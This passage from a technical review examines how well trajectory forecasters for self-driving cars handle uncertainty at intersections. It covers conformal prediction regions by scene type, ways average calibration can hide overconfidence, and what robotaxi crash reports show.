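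Some of the uncertainty in predicting traffic at junctions with SHIFT and the SNGPs comes from the choice of input rather than from the drivers, because the overhead images these models receive don't show signal colours. Suppose a signal is green half the time and 98 per cent of drivers obey it. Without the signal colour in its input, a forecaster has to give "go" and "stop" equal probability, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Adding the colour reduces the entropy to 0.10 nats.

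**Uncertain maps.** A car without a stored map has to estimate the road layout from its cameras, and buildings and other vehicles often hide parts of a junction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, estimate how reliable such a map is. Two output heads, attached to different layers of one image network, each predict the position and type of every map element, and the difference between their predictions is the measure of uncertainty. In an example where tall buildings hide a crossing, the uncertainty is higher at the junction, and in a car park it is higher at the turns. Sun and colleagues describe their measure as epistemic, but more training would not let the cameras see what a building hides.

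They passed this uncertainty to a forecaster called HiVT and compared the results with those from an earlier way of representing map uncertainty. With one map estimator, the miss rate (for six paths and a limit of 2 metres at the endpoint) fell from 7.3 to 5.7 per cent, or by 22 per cent. They report the same reduction for a second map estimator, but its miss rates of 8.6 and 8.0 per cent imply about 8 per cent. With another forecaster, DenseTNT, the miss rate rose for two of the four map estimators. These figures cover junctions and other roads together. This map uncertainty is also absent from the SNGP and SHIFT experiments, which use the maps supplied with the data.

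### Conformal regions for each type of scene

The most direct comparison of scene types is *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* by Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025). They trained a transformer called GameFormer on nuPlan, a data set with over 1,300 hours of driving, to predict trajectories eight seconds ahead. They then fitted conformal regions separately for four types of scene.

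Each region is defined by an interval along the lane and another across it. The method uses a version of conformal prediction that accounts for dependence between errors at different time steps, so the stated coverage applies to the whole path. A forecast counts as a success if the true path stays inside the regions around one of the predicted paths at every time step.

Shu and colleagues also estimate how long each forecast remains usable. They compute a risk score from the uncertainty s along the lane and d across it:

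$$\text{risk}=\max\left\{\frac{1}{1+c_s e^{-s}},\;\frac{1}{1+c_d e^{-d}}\right\}$$

The forecast stops being usable when this score reaches 0.8. The three values in each cell below are for target coverages of 80, 90 and 95 per cent:

| Type of scene | Average area (m²) | Actual coverage (%) | Usable time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 303 / 691 / 1,313 | 83.0 / 91.6 / 95.8 | 1.1 / 0.7 / 0.5 |
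| Lane changes | 69 / 233 / 657 | 82.7 / 88.3 / 93.7 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 41 / 118 / 390 | 84.8 / 92.8 / 96.5 | 2.5 / 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Normal driving | 29 / 96 / 529 | 91.1 / 96.9 / 99.0 | 3.9 / 1.0 / 0.3 |

(Shu and colleagues call the third type "roundabout", but the nuPlan labels they list for it are all for pick-up and drop-off areas.)

Intersections need the largest regions at every level, but the areas aren't quite comparable because actual coverage differs from the target. Normal driving reaches 91.1 per cent coverage with a region of 29 square metres, while intersections need 691 square metres, 24 times as much, to reach 91.6 per cent. The regions for lane changes are too small to meet the 90 and 95 per cent targets. Interpolating between the lane-change results suggests that they would need 440 to 490 square metres to match the coverage at intersections,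 so the region at intersections is about 1.5 times as large as for lane changes, rather than three times.

Ranking the four types by usable time gives a different order. Lane-change forecasts become unusable sooner than intersection forecasts at all three coverage levels, and at 95 per cent intersections have the longest usable time. The order may depend on the constants c_s and c_d, since the score for motion along the lane reaches 0.8 when s reaches ln(4c_s). Shu and colleagues recommend the 80 per cent level because the regions are otherwise too large to be practical.

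Neither measure separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In one of their examples, a vehicle turns left at a junction, but every predicted path has it moving into the lane to its right. Driver unpredictability can't fully explain this error, because a good forecast would have included a left turn among its paths. Retraining the model on more turns and refitting the regions would show how much of the regions' size is due to a lack of data.

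### Turning cars are not the same group as cars at junctions

Several of these results score turning vehicles separately, which makes turns look hard even for a perfect forecaster. At the junction in the worked example, the correct forecast has an NLL of 0.51 for cars that go straight and 1.90 for cars that turn left, because left turns are less common there. No forecaster could remove this difference without knowing in advance which cars will turn.

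This affects the Munich figures, because Chao and colleagues selected the curved paths based on what the road users did next. It also affects Long and colleagues' straight-to-turning experiment. It doesn't undermine the MTR result, which compares the same left turns before and after adding data.

A fair test of whether junctions are harder has to group forecasts by information available when they are made, such as the car's position on the map. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) groups them by whether the road is curved or straight. The average error is 2.26 metres on curved roads and 1.82 on straight ones with a map in the input, and 2.42 and 1.95 metres without one. Error is 24 per cent higher on curves in both cases, so the map reduces error on both kinds of road but doesn't make curves as easy as straight stretches. If most of these curves are ordinary bends, shape and speed make forecasting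 harder even where a driver has no choice of exit.

### How good average calibration can hide overconfidence

A forecaster can be overconfident at junctions and still have an ECE of zero. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts and gives its top path a probability of 0.70 each time:

| Place | Forecasts | Stated probability | Top path correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between junctions | 800 | 0.70 | 600 (75%) | 0.05, underconfident |
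| At junctions | 200 | 0.70 | 100 (50%) | 0.20, overconfident |
| All together | 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 (70%) | 0 |

The two gaps cancel because all the forecasts fall into the same bin. At a junction, this forecaster gives the remaining paths a total probability of 0.30, although one of them is correct half the time. A planner that relied on those probabilities would underestimate the risk from turning vehicles where turns are most common.

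SHIFT's ECE of 0.02 on nuScenes is therefore weak evidence of its calibration at junctions. If a fifth of the test samples were at junctions and the forecasts everywhere else were perfectly calibrated, an average gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy at junctions would produce the same ECE. A gap of that size would be serious for a forecaster of this kind, since the top anchor of the SNGP without prior, for example, is correct in only 17 per cent of cases.

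Manas and colleagues write in their abstract that SHIFT excels in complex scenarios such as intersections. Their evidence is a set of pictures that compare it to the SNGP with rule prior. In the main text, SHIFT predicts the turn direction more accurately. The appendix adds a crossing where the SNGP predicts too high a speed, and a left turn at a three-way junction where both models predict that the car will wait for another vehicle that has priority, although the real driver didn't wait. The two models perform about equally well in overtaking scenes. The paper and its appendices give no scores by type of scene.

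Pictures of single outcomes can't show which model is better calibrated. If most drivers would have waited at that three-way junction, waiting was the right top prediction, and calibration depends on how much probability the models gave to not waiting. The rule prior might have made that probability too low, but one driver's choice can't show whether it did.

This would be easy to check by using the nuScenes maps to sort the 9,041 validation samples by distance from a junction. If 1,800 of them were near one and the top anchor was correct in 17 per cent of these, the standard error of that hit rate would be about 0.9 percentage points. Overlap between samples from the same scene would increase the standard error, but a gap of 0.10 would still be obvious. A developer who found such a gap could fit a separate correction for junctions, just as Shu and colleagues fit separate regions.

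Lane-change forecasts also need such corrections. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, when the predicted probability of a lane change was between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lanes considerably more often than predicted. These forecasts were apparently uncorrected. Correcting the probabilities reduced accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for one of the two models tested. For the other, it improved accuracy in most cases and reduced the calibration error.

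### Are intersections the hardest place?

Whether intersections are hardest depends on the measure. They appear hardest when judged by Shu and colleagues' areas, but lane changes appear hardest when judged by their usable times. In Feng and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, MTR trained on all three data sets had a lower error for turns than for vehicles whose path differed by 50 metres or more from a simple extrapolation. Some of those vehicles may also have been turning, but large changes of speed probably explain many of the differences.

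The transformers that Navarro and colleagues tested lost more accuracy, on average, on unfamiliar but simple roads than in risky scenes. This comparison measures the drop in accuracy, so an intersection can still be harder than a simple road in absolute terms, even if the model loses less accuracy there.

Of the road types that might be harder than intersections, roundabouts are the most difficult to assess. Shu and colleagues report results for a roundabout class, but it contains no roundabouts. Itkina and Kochenderfer's roundabout test also changed the city and the side of the road cars drive on, so it can't isolate the effect of roundabouts.

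High error at a junction doesn't mean a learned forecaster is least useful there. In the emergency-vehicle encounters, constant velocity beat every learned model on average, but one learned model did slightly better at the stop-sign crossing.

Together, these measurements make it likely that forecasts need to be broader at intersections than in most other places, but they don't show that intersections are the hardest place in general. None of them compares calibration at intersections and elsewhere, so it is still unknown whether forecasters are most overconfident at intersections.

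### What robotaxi crashes can add

Crash reports come from real traffic, but they reflect the performance of the whole vehicle, including its sensors, planner and brakes. A car with a poor forecaster can still avoid a crash if its planner is cautious and stops, and another driver can hit the car from behind however good its forecaster is.

Many crashes involving automated vehicles happen near intersections. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) places more than half of these crashes on the approaches to an intersection, 11 per cent in its centre, where the traffic streams cross, and nearly 30 per cent on stretches of road between intersections. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined reports made to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, from 2021 to 2025, which also cover vehicles with driver assistance. Intersections were the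 most common location for crashes in which the vehicle was moving and someone alleged an injury. Neither result accounts for how much of their driving these vehicles do near intersections.

Crashes at intersections are not necessarily the most severe, either. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (2025) found that land use predicted crash severity in San Francisco better than intersections did, with more severe crashes in residential areas. The analysis doesn't control for traffic volume or how often crashes occur.

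*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in NHTSA's reports on automated vehicles with the mix among human drivers in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The main analysis covers 576 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with no human driver on board, 79 per cent of them involving Waymo vehicles. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes count as serious enough for a police report.

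A smaller share could result from a lower rate or from more crashes of other types. But Jang cites a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues that compared rates over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. Crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to human drivers.

Jang's result also depends on a language model that classified the crashes from the operators' written descriptions. The model's overall accuracy on crash type was 74 per cent, but the reports lack the information needed to check its accuracy on turns across another vehicle's path. To check the result without the model, Jang counted every collision between vehicles in which either was making a left turn or a U-turn. By this count, crashes involving turns across another vehicle's path make up a share of robotaxi crashes that is at most 0.57 to 0.76 of the human share. Reweighting the human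 crashes to match the conditions in which robotaxis drive raises that limit to 1.24, however, so such crashes could still make up as large a share for robotaxis as for human drivers.

By contrast, an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding found, as Jang reports, that accidents while turning were about twice as likely for automated vehicles as for human drivers in matched conditions. However, the study included vehicles with driver assistance and matched individual accidents instead of comparing the mix of accident types.

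Jang's data also suggest how caution might contribute. In crashes between vehicles on crossing straight paths, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human drivers in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent. A car that often stops at junctions could avoid many collisions even if its forecasts were badly calibrated. The crash reports don't record the automated vehicles' forecasts.
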